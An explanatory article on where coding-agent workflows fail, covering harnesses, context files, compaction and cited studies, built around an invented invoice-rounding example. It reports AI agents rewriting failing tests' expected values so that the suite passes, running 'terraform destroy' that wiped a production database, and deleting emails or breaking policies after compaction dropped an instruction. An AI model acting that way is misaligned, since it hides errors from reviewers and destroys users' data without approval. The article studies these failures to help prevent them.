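# Where coding-agent workflows fail: context, permissions, verification, diff review and retries

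## What a coding agent is and the steps of its work

A coding agent is a large language model together with software that lets it read a code base, edit files and run commands. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent takes many small actions before it stops and reports. It changes the files itself, whereas a chatbot can only suggest code for someone to paste in. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

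The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" by some researchers), assembles its input, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. Makers change the harness much more often than they retrain a model, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter an agent's behavior even when the model hasn't changed. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, describe the harness as the layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent. A stateless model keeps nothing between calls, so if a command printed an error a minute ago, the model can use that error only if the harness sends the error again.

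### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle Codex runs through. Other coding agents follow the same cycle with small differences.

1. The harness builds the input. This contains the maker's own instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and facts such as the current folder. It usually also contains a context file, a standing instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of each session.
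2. The model answers with a message to the developer or with a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. A typical tool call names a shell command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.
3. The harness checks the request against its permissions and, if the request passes, runs it.
4. The harness adds the request and its result to the history and sends the whole thing, now longer, back to the model.

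The check in step 3 varies by harness. For the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness from scratch with three gates. The first blocks any file path that leads outside the project folder. The second blocks edits to files that the agent has not yet read in the session. The third classifies each action as allow, ask or deny, where "ask" triggers an approval prompt, a request for someone to allow or refuse the action before it runs.

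A refusal does not stop the loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that in Claude Code the model receives a rejection message in place of the result, then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Fan and colleagues' harness handles command errors the same way, returning them to the model as text so that it can correct a mistyped path, for example, and continue.

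The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, whether or not the code works. A message such as "Fixed the bug, all tests pass now" ends the run even if it is false. The loop can also run for a long time. Anthropic's kit for developers who build their own agents has no default limit on rounds or cost, though developers can set both. Fan and colleagues capped each task at 300 steps and stopped a run after eight identical failing calls in a row.

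Because the harness keeps resending the history, the input can become too long for the model. Models process text as tokens, pieces of text that each correspond to a number in the model's vocabulary. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at one time, and Bolin notes that it has to hold the output as well as the input. If the first input is 10,000 tokens long and every round adds 3,000, the fortieth call sends 127,000 tokens, which leaves a model with a 128,000-token window only 1,000 for its answer. In experiments by Fan and colleagues with a window of about that size, the median run took around 40 rounds with the smallest of their four models and just over 70 with the largest.

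Sources define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything from the developer's request to the final message, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while Anthropic uses it for a single round trip through the model and its tools. A cap of 50 turns is therefore strict under Anthropic's definition and almost meaningless under Bolin's. "Attempt" is a safer term for one run of the agent on a task, from its start until it stops or someone stops it.

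### An invented example: the invoice that is a cent off

A hypothetical small company keeps its billing software in one repository, which holds the program's files and a record of past changes to them. The repository has 400 files and a suite of 1,200 tests, small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with an expected value. The whole suite takes six minutes to run, an average of 0.3 seconds per test.

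Someone in accounts notices that invoice totals sometimes differ by a cent from those in the company's ledger. A developer tells an agent, "Fix the rounding error in invoice totals."

An invoice with three lines of €1.16 each and a 10 percent tax shows the cause. The invoice code rounds the tax on each line from €0.116 to €0.12, so the tax is €0.36 and the customer pays €3.84. The ledger code adds the lines first and rounds once. Its tax on €3.48 is €0.348, which rounds to €0.35, for a total of €3.83. The ledger is right, because the accounts department's rule is to round once, at the end. Only two people in accounts know this rule, and it appears in none of the 400 files.

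The developer's computer can connect to a staging database, where colleagues run tests on a copy of the live data. An old deployment script, unrelated to invoices, contains a credential for the company's cloud account.

In a good attempt, the agent might search the files for rounding code, read the invoice module and the ledger module, run the few tests that cover invoices, change the calculation, run the full suite and report back. This produces a diff, the line-by-line record of what a change adds to and removes from the code. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged into the shared code, and a colleague reads it.

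### Five decisions that people make

Whether the attempt goes well depends partly on choices that the model does not make, or makes only because nobody else did.

- Context. The developer decides what to write in the task, and the project's context file supplies the rest. Here the question is whether anybody passes on the accounts department's rule.
- Boundaries and approvals. Somebody decides which files, network addresses and programs the agent's commands can reach, and which actions have to wait for a yes. A technical limit on reach is a sandbox. Without one, both the staging database and the credential are open to the agent.
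- Verification. Something has to decide that the result is correct. That something is the oracle, usually a set of tests. Time comes into it as well, because ten full runs of this suite take an hour.
- Review. A person reads the diff, or skims it, or merges it on the strength of the green test results.
- Retry. After a failed attempt the developer can continue in the same session, begin again from nothing, or fix the bug by hand.

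The five places where things go wrong are connected, so they don't each have a separate remedy. You can see this in the invoice example if the developer leaves the rule out.

The model now has two modules that give different results and no information about which is correct. The task mentions "invoice totals" but doesn't say whether they are too high or too low. Suppose the agent changes the ledger to match the invoice, so that both give €3.84. A few ledger tests fail because they check for €3.83, so the agent updates the expected values, and all 1,200 tests pass. The reviewer sees passing tests and a short diff that removes an inconsistency, and approves the change. A week later accounts complains again, and the developer starts a second attempt in a repository whose tests now enforce the wrong rule. One sentence missing from the task has led to incorrect tests, a mistaken approval and a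 worse starting point for the retry.

A mistake about boundaries can affect later steps in the same way. For example, an agent might connect to the staging database to look at real invoices and also recalculate the stored totals. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the code edits, but Anthropic warns that changes to databases and other remote systems can't be undone this way. If the developer restores the files and tries again, the agent may find the altered totals in the database and treat them as evidence of the correct totals.

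Even an ordinary text search across the repository can expose the credential by printing the line that contains it. The line then becomes part of the history, which the harness sends to the model with every later call. Claude Code also saves the line on the developer's machine, in a plain text file that records each message, tool use and result.

### The system view and its limits

This account rests on the claim that an agent's reliability depends on the decisions around the loop as well as on the model. Fu and colleagues make a version of this claim in their survey, attributing the bottleneck partly to the model's reasoning and partly to the system that connects the model's output to actions.

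*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the fullest account of the work around the model. This book-length review draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 records from practitioners, 29 benchmark records and 17 cases from systems Jarmak runs herself. She arranges the work as a chain of six links, each of which determines what the next can rely on: measurement, grading, containment and recovery, retrieval and context, review and accountability, and the allocation of work and money. Measurement comes first because, she argues, every later practice must be judged by a measured comparison. A single task, such as the invoice, goes through much the same links in a different order, starting with context.

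Two of her points apply directly here. The first is that a fault in an early step can look like a fault in a later one, as when missing context makes review appear ineffective. The colleague who approved the ledger change looks careless, but nobody had shown them the rule. The second, which she calls repair asymmetry, is that adding something at the end of the chain is usually easier than fixing the start, but the addition then depends on the same faulty input. If the company added 200 more tests to the billing software and the agent derived their expected values from the current code, every new test would confirm €3.84 again.

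Later steps cannot catch an error when all their information comes from the step that went wrong. Jarmak states a broader principle without exceptions, that confidence downstream "cannot repair evidence lost upstream". That seems too strong for everyday work, since a reviewer who happened to know the accounting rule would have caught the error in a minute. The narrower claim is also more useful, because it suggests giving the reviewer or the tests their own source of information.

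She is unusually open about the limits of her review. Her search was structured but not exhaustive, and she could not run the planned searches of three large databases (the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Scopus). She graded the evidence alone, with no independent graders for comparison. The strength of the evidence also varies widely. In the part on measurement, 56 percent of the items earn her top grade, compared with 10 percent in the part on containment and recovery and none in her chapter on isolating agents. Among 52 practices that she ranked by urgency, the correlation between urgency and having at least one strong piece of evidence was practically zero (-0.004). Some of her most urgent advice therefore rests on arguments about how failures happen, such as the argument that a single credential with access to both the live data and the backups can be used to destroy both.

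Scale is another limit, and it matters for the invoice. She assumes a large organization with many repositories, several programming languages and test suites too slow to run in full on every change. A company with 400 files and a six-minute suite does not fit that description, and she says that applying her results to one small repository is an assumption to test.

One of her own measurements gives reason for caution about the whole claim. She improved the part of a system that finds relevant code for the agent, and it did substantially better on three separate measures. But the final score rose by only 0.0349 over 370 paired tasks, and she later found that she had understated the uncertainty in that figure. So a real improvement to the system around an agent may hardly show in the finished work.

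Other researchers have studied the question by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness, and their results disagree. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports large gains when the context window is tight and close results when it is ample. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that no harness leads consistently across seven models. In *ShellBench* (2026), the typical shift in pass rate ranges from 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the harness.

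These comparisons test only part of the claim. They change the harness, while the benchmark gives every harness the same task text and grading. They therefore don't measure the effect of a developer forgetting the accounting rule or a colleague skimming the diff. How people write tasks and review changes could have a large effect even if the difference between harnesses is small, but these comparisons don't show that it does.

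Jarmak, too, writes that the model "matters enormously". In the invoice case, a better model might have noticed that two modules conflicted and asked the user which was right, and Claude Code includes a tool for doing so. The two sides in effect disagree about whether to blame the €3.84 on the developer who left out the rule or on the model that did not ask.

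## Writing the task and the standing instructions

A developer can put the information an agent needs in the task brief, which is the request for a single job such as the invoice fix, or in the context file, which holds what every job in the repository needs. The invoice example went wrong because the accounting rule, which could have gone in either place, was missing from both.

### A poor brief and a good one

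The developer in that example wrote seven words:

> Fix the rounding error in invoice totals.

A better brief might read:

> Invoice totals sometimes differ by a cent from the ledger. The ledger is right. Accounts rounds tax once, on the sum of the lines. Change the invoice calculation to follow that rule. At 10 percent tax, three lines of €1.16 must total €3.83 (we now charge €3.84), and three lines of €1.14 must total €3.76 (we now charge €3.75). Add both as tests. You are finished when both pass and nothing else fails, except invoice tests that expect an old total. List those in your report and don't change them. Don't change the ledger code, its tests or any database. The invoice calculation is probably in billing/invoice.py. The ledger's version is in billing/ledger.py.

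The goal includes a test of whether the agent has reached it. Exact amounts work better here than "make the totals match", because the agent could make them match by changing either module. The two amounts also produce errors in opposite directions. When tax is rounded line by line, the tax on €1.14 goes down from €0.114 to €0.11, so the customer pays a cent too little. A patch that took a cent off every total would pass the €1.16 test but fail the €1.14 test.

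The task then lists what must not change, starting with the ledger. The exception for old invoice tests also matters, because some of the 1,200 tests may expect €3.84, and an agent told to make every test pass has a reason to restore the wrong calculation.

While building a test set for coding agents, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that many issue reports were too vague to test and some pull requests had no description at all. They had a language model rewrite each task under headings that included expected behavior, observed behavior and specification. The rewritten tasks averaged 212 words. They suggest what a task needs before anyone can judge the result, but they don't show how much a good brief helps.

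### Pointing to the relevant files

The model has to find the relevant code with tool calls. The simplest method is to search for a word such as "round" through the shell (the command line), open the files that contain it, and then search for the names used in them. Some harnesses prepare an index instead. One kind represents each piece of code as a list of numbers so that a search can match by meaning, and another stores a graph of which functions call which.

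*ContextBench* (2026) compared five agents, all using GPT-5, a 2025 model, on 500 tasks for which expert developers had marked the code needed. The agent that had only shell commands found 68 percent of the needed files, while the other four found between 61 and 73 percent. Of the files it opened, 71 percent were needed, compared with 34 to 54 percent for the others. The paper concludes that elaborate search may be over-engineered. One agent, which used a graph, solved slightly more tasks than the shell-only agent, 51.2 percent against 47.2 percent, but a gap of that size on 500 tasks could be chance.

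Text search fails when the needed file doesn't contain the expected word. Suppose the ledger module rounds by calling a helper named to_cents. A search for "round" finds the file that defines the helper but misses the ledger. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) collects cases like this from real projects, such as an error message that names a test file when the cause is somewhere else. On 287 such samples, the agents touched none of the needed files in 27 to 35 percent of cases.

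Gloaguen and colleagues report a much lower figure, with only 3 percent of agents touching none of the files that the developers' own fix had changed. The difference probably comes from which files each team counted as needed. Qin and Xie often leave out the file that the request already names and ask for the next one, such as a related test or a second module that contains a constraint. If that explains the gap, agents usually reach the obvious file and more often miss the one that would have changed their approach. In the invoice example, the obvious file is the invoice module and the other is the ledger.

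Jarmak describes a fixed pipeline that picks files, then functions, then lines, and then tests the patch. A failing test can expose a wrong choice of line, but if the pipeline leaves out the right file, no later stage can choose a line in it, however good the model is. She also reports an experiment by Sepidband and colleagues (2026) on 500 tasks, in which supplying the relevant files improved repair 15 to 17 times as much as narrowing the location further.

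Most current agents can search again at any time, so the rule is less strict for them. But if an agent never opens the ledger module, decides that the fault is in how the invoice displays amounts, and sees all 1,200 tests pass, it has no reason to search again. Another attempt may not help either. *SWE-Replay* (2026) shows a case where repeated attempts stayed on message.py while the fix belonged in utils.py.

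Naming the files that need to change helps the agent. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) ran three models on 500 tasks each, with and without a list of the files that the accepted fix had changed. The agent could still look elsewhere. With the list, success rose from 44.7 to 52.4 percent, and the average run was about two and a half minutes shorter. When a small model guessed the files instead, success reached about 49 percent, although its list matched the true one exactly only about half the time. A guess such as "probably in billing/invoice.py" is therefore worth including in the task even if it may be wrong.

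Pointing to the right files does not guarantee a solution, though. Nearly half of Al Awad and Ivanov's runs failed even with the correct list. *Beyond Localization* (2026) found much the same with three older repair systems on 300 tasks. Correct locations raised the number of tasks they solved from 84 to 121, from 88 to 129 and from 98 to 117, but none solved half.

### Facts that the code does not contain

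The accounting rule isn't in the code, so the model can't find it by searching. The code also doesn't show which of two databases is live, which customers depend on an odd behavior, or what a colleague is changing this week. Without such facts, the model infers an answer from the files, and that answer can be wrong.

A well-known case is the deletion of the DataTalks.Club course platform, which Fortune (2026) reported on 18 March. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed the cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks according to written descriptions. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Without this file, it treats every resource in the descriptions as not yet created.

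Fortune puts the root cause in a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's own post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a longer chain of events on the evening of 26 February:

1. He had the agent add the new site to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. The state file was still on his old computer. Terraform, finding no record of the live platform, began to create a second copy of it. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed.
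3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder over, with the real state file in it, and told the agent about it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and the real state file replaced the nearly empty one. He did not notice.
5. The agent proposed to run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run.

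The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of student submissions. One database table alone had 1,943,200 rows. The command also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours later.

The missing state file explains the duplicates but not the deletion. When the agent ran the destroy command, the state file correctly described the live platform, but Grigorev mistakenly believed that it listed only duplicates.

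A better brief would have helped at step 2. It could have read: "This project already runs our live course platform. The plan should add five or six resources and delete none. If it shows anything else, stop." In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he expected those numbers, but Terraform proposed about a hundred resources.

It is less clear that any wording would have helped at step 5. In the interview, Grigorev says he had told the agent not to touch production, to delete only the new resources, and to show him the list first. The instruction was good, but the state file changed after he gave it. He now runs every destructive command himself and has added deletion protection that does not depend on instructions.

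### What studies of context files have found

Facts that apply to every task belong in the context file, so nobody has to remember them each time. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Agent makers recommend these files, and several agents include a command that generates one. Three studies from 2026 tested whether the files help, and their results seem to conflict.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had Codex redo 124 small changes from 10 repositories, each with and without the repository's own AGENTS.md file. With the file, average output fell by 20 percent, from 5,745 tokens to 4,591, and median output fell by 17 percent. Median running time fell by 29 percent, from 99 seconds to 70. They did not test whether the resulting code was correct. They inspected 50 tasks, but only to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

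In their February evaluation, Gloaguen and colleagues measured agents' success on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files, and on 300 tasks from popular repositories that had none. They tested four combinations of agent and model with no context file, with a file generated by the agent's own command and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

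Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular repositories and by 2 points on the others. The developers' files raised the rate by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised cost by 20 to 23 percent, and the developers' files added about three steps per task.

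The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which Gloaguen and colleagues think explains the extra cost. Most generated files contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

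*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared coding agents given no context file, the full file with every call, or a set of short documents they could open at any point. The study covered 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without a file and 56 percent with either the full file or the short documents. Codex passed 59 percent without a file, 57 percent with the full file and 53 percent with the short documents. Chance could easily account for these differences.

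The finding of "no measurable effect" is weak because the study used only 17 tasks. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would miss even a true difference of 30 points almost half the time, and that detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. The close look at the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri attributes such failures to a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge about the repository. I think one more sentence in the brief might have prevented some of them, whatever the context file contained.

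### Why the results differ

The two studies that measured success found no significant change, and Lulla and colleagues didn't measure it. The disagreement is about effort, even though the January and February studies both ran Codex with closely related models. The files were associated with a fifth less output in the January study, but in February the developers' files raised GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens by 20 percent.

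Khatri suggests that the choice of agent explains the disagreement, because a context file can only make a difference on borderline tasks, and a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or hopeless for another. The point about borderline tasks is good, but Khatri wrongly describes the February evaluation as a study of Claude-family agents. Three of its four combinations used other models, two of them in Codex.

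Differences in the tasks and files seem a more likely reason. Lulla and colleagues kept only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, while the February tasks averaged 119 lines and went up to 1,973. They also chose repositories whose context files covered conventions, structure and a project description. Such a file may save an agent time on a small job by explaining how the project works, but prompt more testing on a larger one, though nobody has tested this directly.

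The measures differ as well. Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, and output is a small part of what an agent processes. In the January runs without a file, agents averaged 5,745 output tokens and 353,010 input tokens, and the median input rose slightly when the file was present. A file could therefore reduce output without reducing the total cost.

None of the three studies tests the invoice case. In January and February the agents received detailed task descriptions, which already contained much of what a context file might have added. The accounting rule is a fact the agent could not work out for itself, and Khatri says that the study leaves open whether a file containing such a fact would help.

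### What a context file costs

The harness resends everything with each call, so a 2,000-token context file adds 120,000 input tokens to a run of 60 calls. The developers' files in the February evaluation were shorter on average, at 641 words, or somewhere under 1,000 tokens.

The bill is smaller than the count suggests because makers charge less for cached text, which is input the model has already processed in an earlier call. In the January runs, about 93 percent of input tokens were cached. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the file costs the equivalent of 2,000 full-price tokens on the first call and 200 on each of the other 59, or 13,800 in total.

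A failed search costs more than the file. Suppose the agent spends three early rounds in the wrong part of the repository, and each round adds 3,000 tokens to the history. If 47 calls follow, each one resends those 9,000 useless tokens, for a total of 423,000 input tokens, or about 50,000 after the same discount. That is roughly three and a half times the cost of the file, so the file saves money if it prevents one such search in every three runs.

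Standing instructions are worth the added tokens only if they prevent failed searches. Overviews are often the longest part of the file, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that they did not shorten the search. It makes more sense to judge each line separately. A 30-token rule adds only 1,800 input tokens over 60 calls, so it is worth having even if it prevents a failed search in only one run out of 200.

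### What to put in the file

Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for now, and to write down only what the agent needs and can't find in the repository's existing documentation. For the billing software, that might come to three lines:

> When calculating tax, add up the lines, then round once. The accounts team sets this rule. The full test suite takes six minutes, so while working, run only the tests for the module you are changing. Run the full suite once before you finish. Don't write to the staging database, because other people use it.

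Some evidence supports the line about the test suite. One of Khatri's repositories had a context file warning that the full suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average run was about ten minutes shorter with the file. Khatri found this pattern only afterwards, in five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file.

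Details of the current job, such as the €3.83 example and the ban on editing the ledger, stay in the brief. Next month somebody may have a good reason to change the ledger, and a ban left in the context file would get in the way.

Rules also need to be in the file that the harness loads automatically. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents with no reminder opened a separate policy file in 12 of 347 runs. How the file is laid out seems to matter much less. The paper also cites 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the file's structure had no detectable effect on whether the agent complied.

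An agent may not follow a rule even after reading it, and compliance can decline as a session gets longer. In another experiment cited there, agents complied with 67 percent of the rules when the rules were only in the prompt, and with 88 percent when software outside the model checked them. The billing company can enforce its tax rule this way, because the two tests in the good brief will fail whenever an agent or a person goes back to rounding line by line.

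## Keeping the context usable during a long run

A good brief and a short context file take up little of the context window. During a run, the window fills mostly with tool output, such as opened files, search results and test logs. Each result stays in the history until something removes or shortens it.

Suppose the agent fixing the invoices has a context window of 64,000 tokens. The maker's instructions and the developer's brief take up 6,000, and each test run adds a log of 4,000. If nothing else counted, the history would reach 62,000 tokens after fourteen logs, and the fifteenth wouldn't fit. A real run reaches the limit sooner because opened files and the agent's own messages also count.

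A harness that can't handle a full context window ends the run with an error, leaving any half-finished edits in the files. Most harnesses therefore use compaction, which shortens the history to fit the window.

### Three ways to shorten the history

- Removing old tool output. The harness replaces an old result with a one-line stub that gives its length. This needs no extra call to the model, but the agent has to run the command again if it wants the details.
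- Storing it for recall. The harness leaves the same kind of stub but saves the original outside the window. The stub includes a number that the model can use to get the text back.
- Summarizing. A model writes a summary of the older part of the history, and the summary replaces it. This costs an extra call, and the model decides what to leave out, but it also shortens the agent's own messages.

The harness that Fan and colleagues built can combine all three, using a soft threshold at 60 percent of the usable window and a hard threshold at 85 percent. If all 64,000 tokens are usable, these fall at 38,400 and 54,400. After each round, the harness does the following:

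1. It adds the new message, tool call and result to the history. If the model asked for a stored result, the harness puts that back too.
2. It sets aside the preamble and the most recent rounds, which stay word for word. The recent rounds can take up to 30 percent of the window, here 19,200 tokens, and always include at least two rounds. Everything in between is the middle.
3. If the history is below the soft threshold, it stops here.
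4. Otherwise it stores every bulky tool result in the middle and leaves stubs.
5. If the history still reaches the hard threshold, the model summarizes the oldest part of the middle and updates any earlier summary.

In the invoice example, the ninth log brings the history to 42,000 tokens. The harness keeps the last four logs and replaces the first five with stubs. Each stub is 50 tokens, so the history shrinks to 22,250. The history passes the soft threshold again at the fourteenth log, and the harness replaces five more logs. The fifteenth log then brings the history to only 26,500 tokens.

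Summarizing starts much later, when the history reaches the hard threshold. This happens around round 60 if the agent also writes 500 tokens of its own per round, because stubs can't shrink those.

### What the harness study found

In September 2026 Fan and colleagues compared this staged method with no context management and with three simpler methods (removal alone, removal with recall, and summarizing alone). They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs. They tested each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark in 22 settings, for a total of 176. Twenty of the 22 combined the five methods with four window sizes, and the other two tested planning and tools.

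The table gives the share of SWE-Bench tasks solved and the average cost per task, with no management and with the staged method.

| Window (tokens) | Method | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | None | 9.4%, $0.04 | 11.4%, $0.05 | 6.4%, $0.26 | 12.6%, $0.87 |
| 32,000 | Staged | 21.2%, $0.11 | 42.2%, $0.17 | 55.6%, $1.45 | 63.8%, $2.04 |
| 64,000 | None | 20.8%, $0.07 | 34.0%, $0.10 | 29.4%, $0.97 | 52.8%, $2.47 |
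| 64,000 | Staged | 25.8%, $0.08 | 41.8%, $0.21 | 63.4%, $1.78 | 66.0%, $2.48 |
| 96,000 | None | 24.0%, $0.09 | 39.6%, $0.20 | 51.0%, $1.60 | 66.2%, $3.01 |
| 96,000 | Staged | 24.8%, $0.09 | 43.4%, $0.30 | 66.8%, $1.97 | 68.6%, $2.85 |
| 128,000 | None | 24.8%, $0.09 | 40.2%, $0.25 | 59.8%, $2.08 | 67.4%, $3.27 |
| 128,000 | Staged | 25.2%, $0.09 | 44.0%, $0.34 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 68.6%, $3.14 |

The unmanaged runs at 32,000 tokens cost little per task because most of them ended early. The largest Nemotron model cost $0.26 per task without management, but it solved so few tasks that each solution cost about $4.06. With the staged method, each solution cost about $2.61.

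Averaged over all four managed methods and all four models, context management added 35.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench with a 32,000-token window but only 2.7 with a 128,000-token window. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8. The share of unmanaged SWE-Bench runs that overflowed the window fell from 78.7 percent at 32,000 tokens to 8.7 percent at 128,000. No managed run overflowed at any size.

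A rough calculation suggests that avoiding overflow explains nearly all of the gain. At 32,000 tokens, managed runs solved about 46 percent of SWE-Bench tasks. If the 78.7 percent of unmanaged runs that overflowed had succeeded at that rate, the gain would have been about 36 points, close to what the study measured. The run records fit this explanation. Most unmanaged runs at 32,000 tokens ended while the agent was still looking for the bug. Managed runs went through the same phases in similar proportions, but they lasted long enough to reach editing and testing.

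The four managed methods solved similar numbers of tasks. Averaged over the window sizes, the staged method was the cheapest of the four in seven of the eight pairs, because removing old output early often made a summary unnecessary. This cost ranking may not hold for every product. The study lists a single input price per model, with no discount for cached text, and a harness that rewrites the middle of the history loses the cached copy of everything after that point.

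Recall added almost no benefit. Removal with recall beat plain removal in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered recall, no agent used it. Fan and colleagues don't test why, but it may be because the stub suggests reading the file or running the command again. That is often better than recall, because a test log from before the last edit describes code that has since changed.

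### Planning and shell-only tools

The planning tool kept a to-do list outside the history and showed it to the model before every call. It raised the smallest Nemotron's score on SWE-Bench from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. Without the tool, half of that model's runs ended within five rounds, and 68.6 percent ended before any edit to the code. For the two strongest models, planning mainly saved money. Cost per task fell from $3.31 to $2.33 for the largest Nemotron and from $4.65 to $3.14 for Mistral, but success rates also fell slightly. Most of the saving came from fewer checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues call those checks redundant, which is plausible on a benchmark, but skipping them is riskier in a project with weak tests.

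The other test removed the file and search tools and left only the shell. The largest Nemotron improved from 65.8 to 69.4 percent on SWE-Bench, while its cost fell from $2.33 to $1.11. It combined several operations in one command and made 32 percent fewer calls, so there was less history to resend. Mistral fell from 68.6 to 45.4 percent on the same tasks but gained almost seven points on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in the shell. The smallest Nemotron did worse on both benchmarks, often because it called tools that no longer existed.

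Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. They also tested planning and tools only with the staged method at 128,000 tokens.

### Accuracy inside the window

Some newer models accept a million tokens, which makes overflow less common. But a long input can lower accuracy even when it fits, an effect researchers call context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. As the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, although one model's accuracy didn't fall. Most models also made up more answers about things the documents didn't contain.

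*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the input grew longer, even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and nothing distracted it. The study covered only five models and four tasks. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that longer input also reduced the accuracy of two more recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, and that both made least use of evidence near the middle.

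Results on code vary more by model. *FronTalk* (2026) had models build web pages over many rounds of feedback. Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse in later rounds, and shortening its context helped, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well.

Some developers become cautious once the context window is about 40 percent full. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes this as a rule of thumb with no proven threshold. Fan and colleagues' figures allow a rough test. Their staged method summarizes at 54,400 tokens in a 64,000-token window, which is roughly like compacting a 128,000-token window when it is 42 percent full. Three of the four models did 2.2 to 2.6 points worse with the smaller window than with the full 128,000 tokens, and the fourth did 0.6 points better, so compacting early did not generally improve success in this range.

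Length may have done so little harm here because an agent usually needs only a few recent results for its next step, and those are at the end of the history. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) similarly argues that many repeated calls don't amount to real use of a long context. Models failed when they had to fix a bug in one go from a long input.

Since the limit depends on the model and the work, Jarmak recommends measuring it. A team gives the model the same tasks at several context sizes, starting with only the necessary material and then adding realistic files and logs. The team repeats each run and sets the limit below the smallest size at which any important task becomes unreliable. A small company may not find this worth the expense, but it can at least avoid printing a 4,000-token log when the failing lines are enough.

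### How an instruction disappears

Compaction can also remove an instruction that still applies. Suppose that halfway through the invoice run the developer types, "Leave the staging database alone today, a colleague is testing on it." Ten rounds later, the harness summarizes the older history. The summary includes the goal, the edited files and the next step, which is to check the new totals against real invoices, but it omits the warning. The agent then connects to the staging database to run the check.

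The summary prompt in Fan and colleagues' harness has headings for the goal, files, errors, pending work and next step, but none for constraints. The harness keeps the preamble word for word, so the original brief is safe, but the summary can drop an instruction that arrives later.

In a widely reported incident in February 2026, an assistant called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested whether agents still follow such instructions after their history is compacted. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction,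 it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

They also studied 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, along with the coding-agent runs that followed. The best summarizing method kept only 28.6 percent of the constraints. Some of the lost ones may no longer have mattered by then, so this figure doesn't measure how often a loss would cause harm.

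*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether agents forget rules because the context is long or because compaction has replaced the history with a summary. The rules were company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule while the full history was present, but agents broke rules in 30 percent of runs after compaction. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen edited the summary by hand. The agent broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back.

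The 30 percent figure comes from deliberately short summaries. When Chen allowed 300 words, 88 percent of the rules survived and only 7 percent of runs broke one. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 percent after four rounds. Company-specific rules were most at risk, because models tend to follow general safety norms, such as protecting customers' personal data, without being told.

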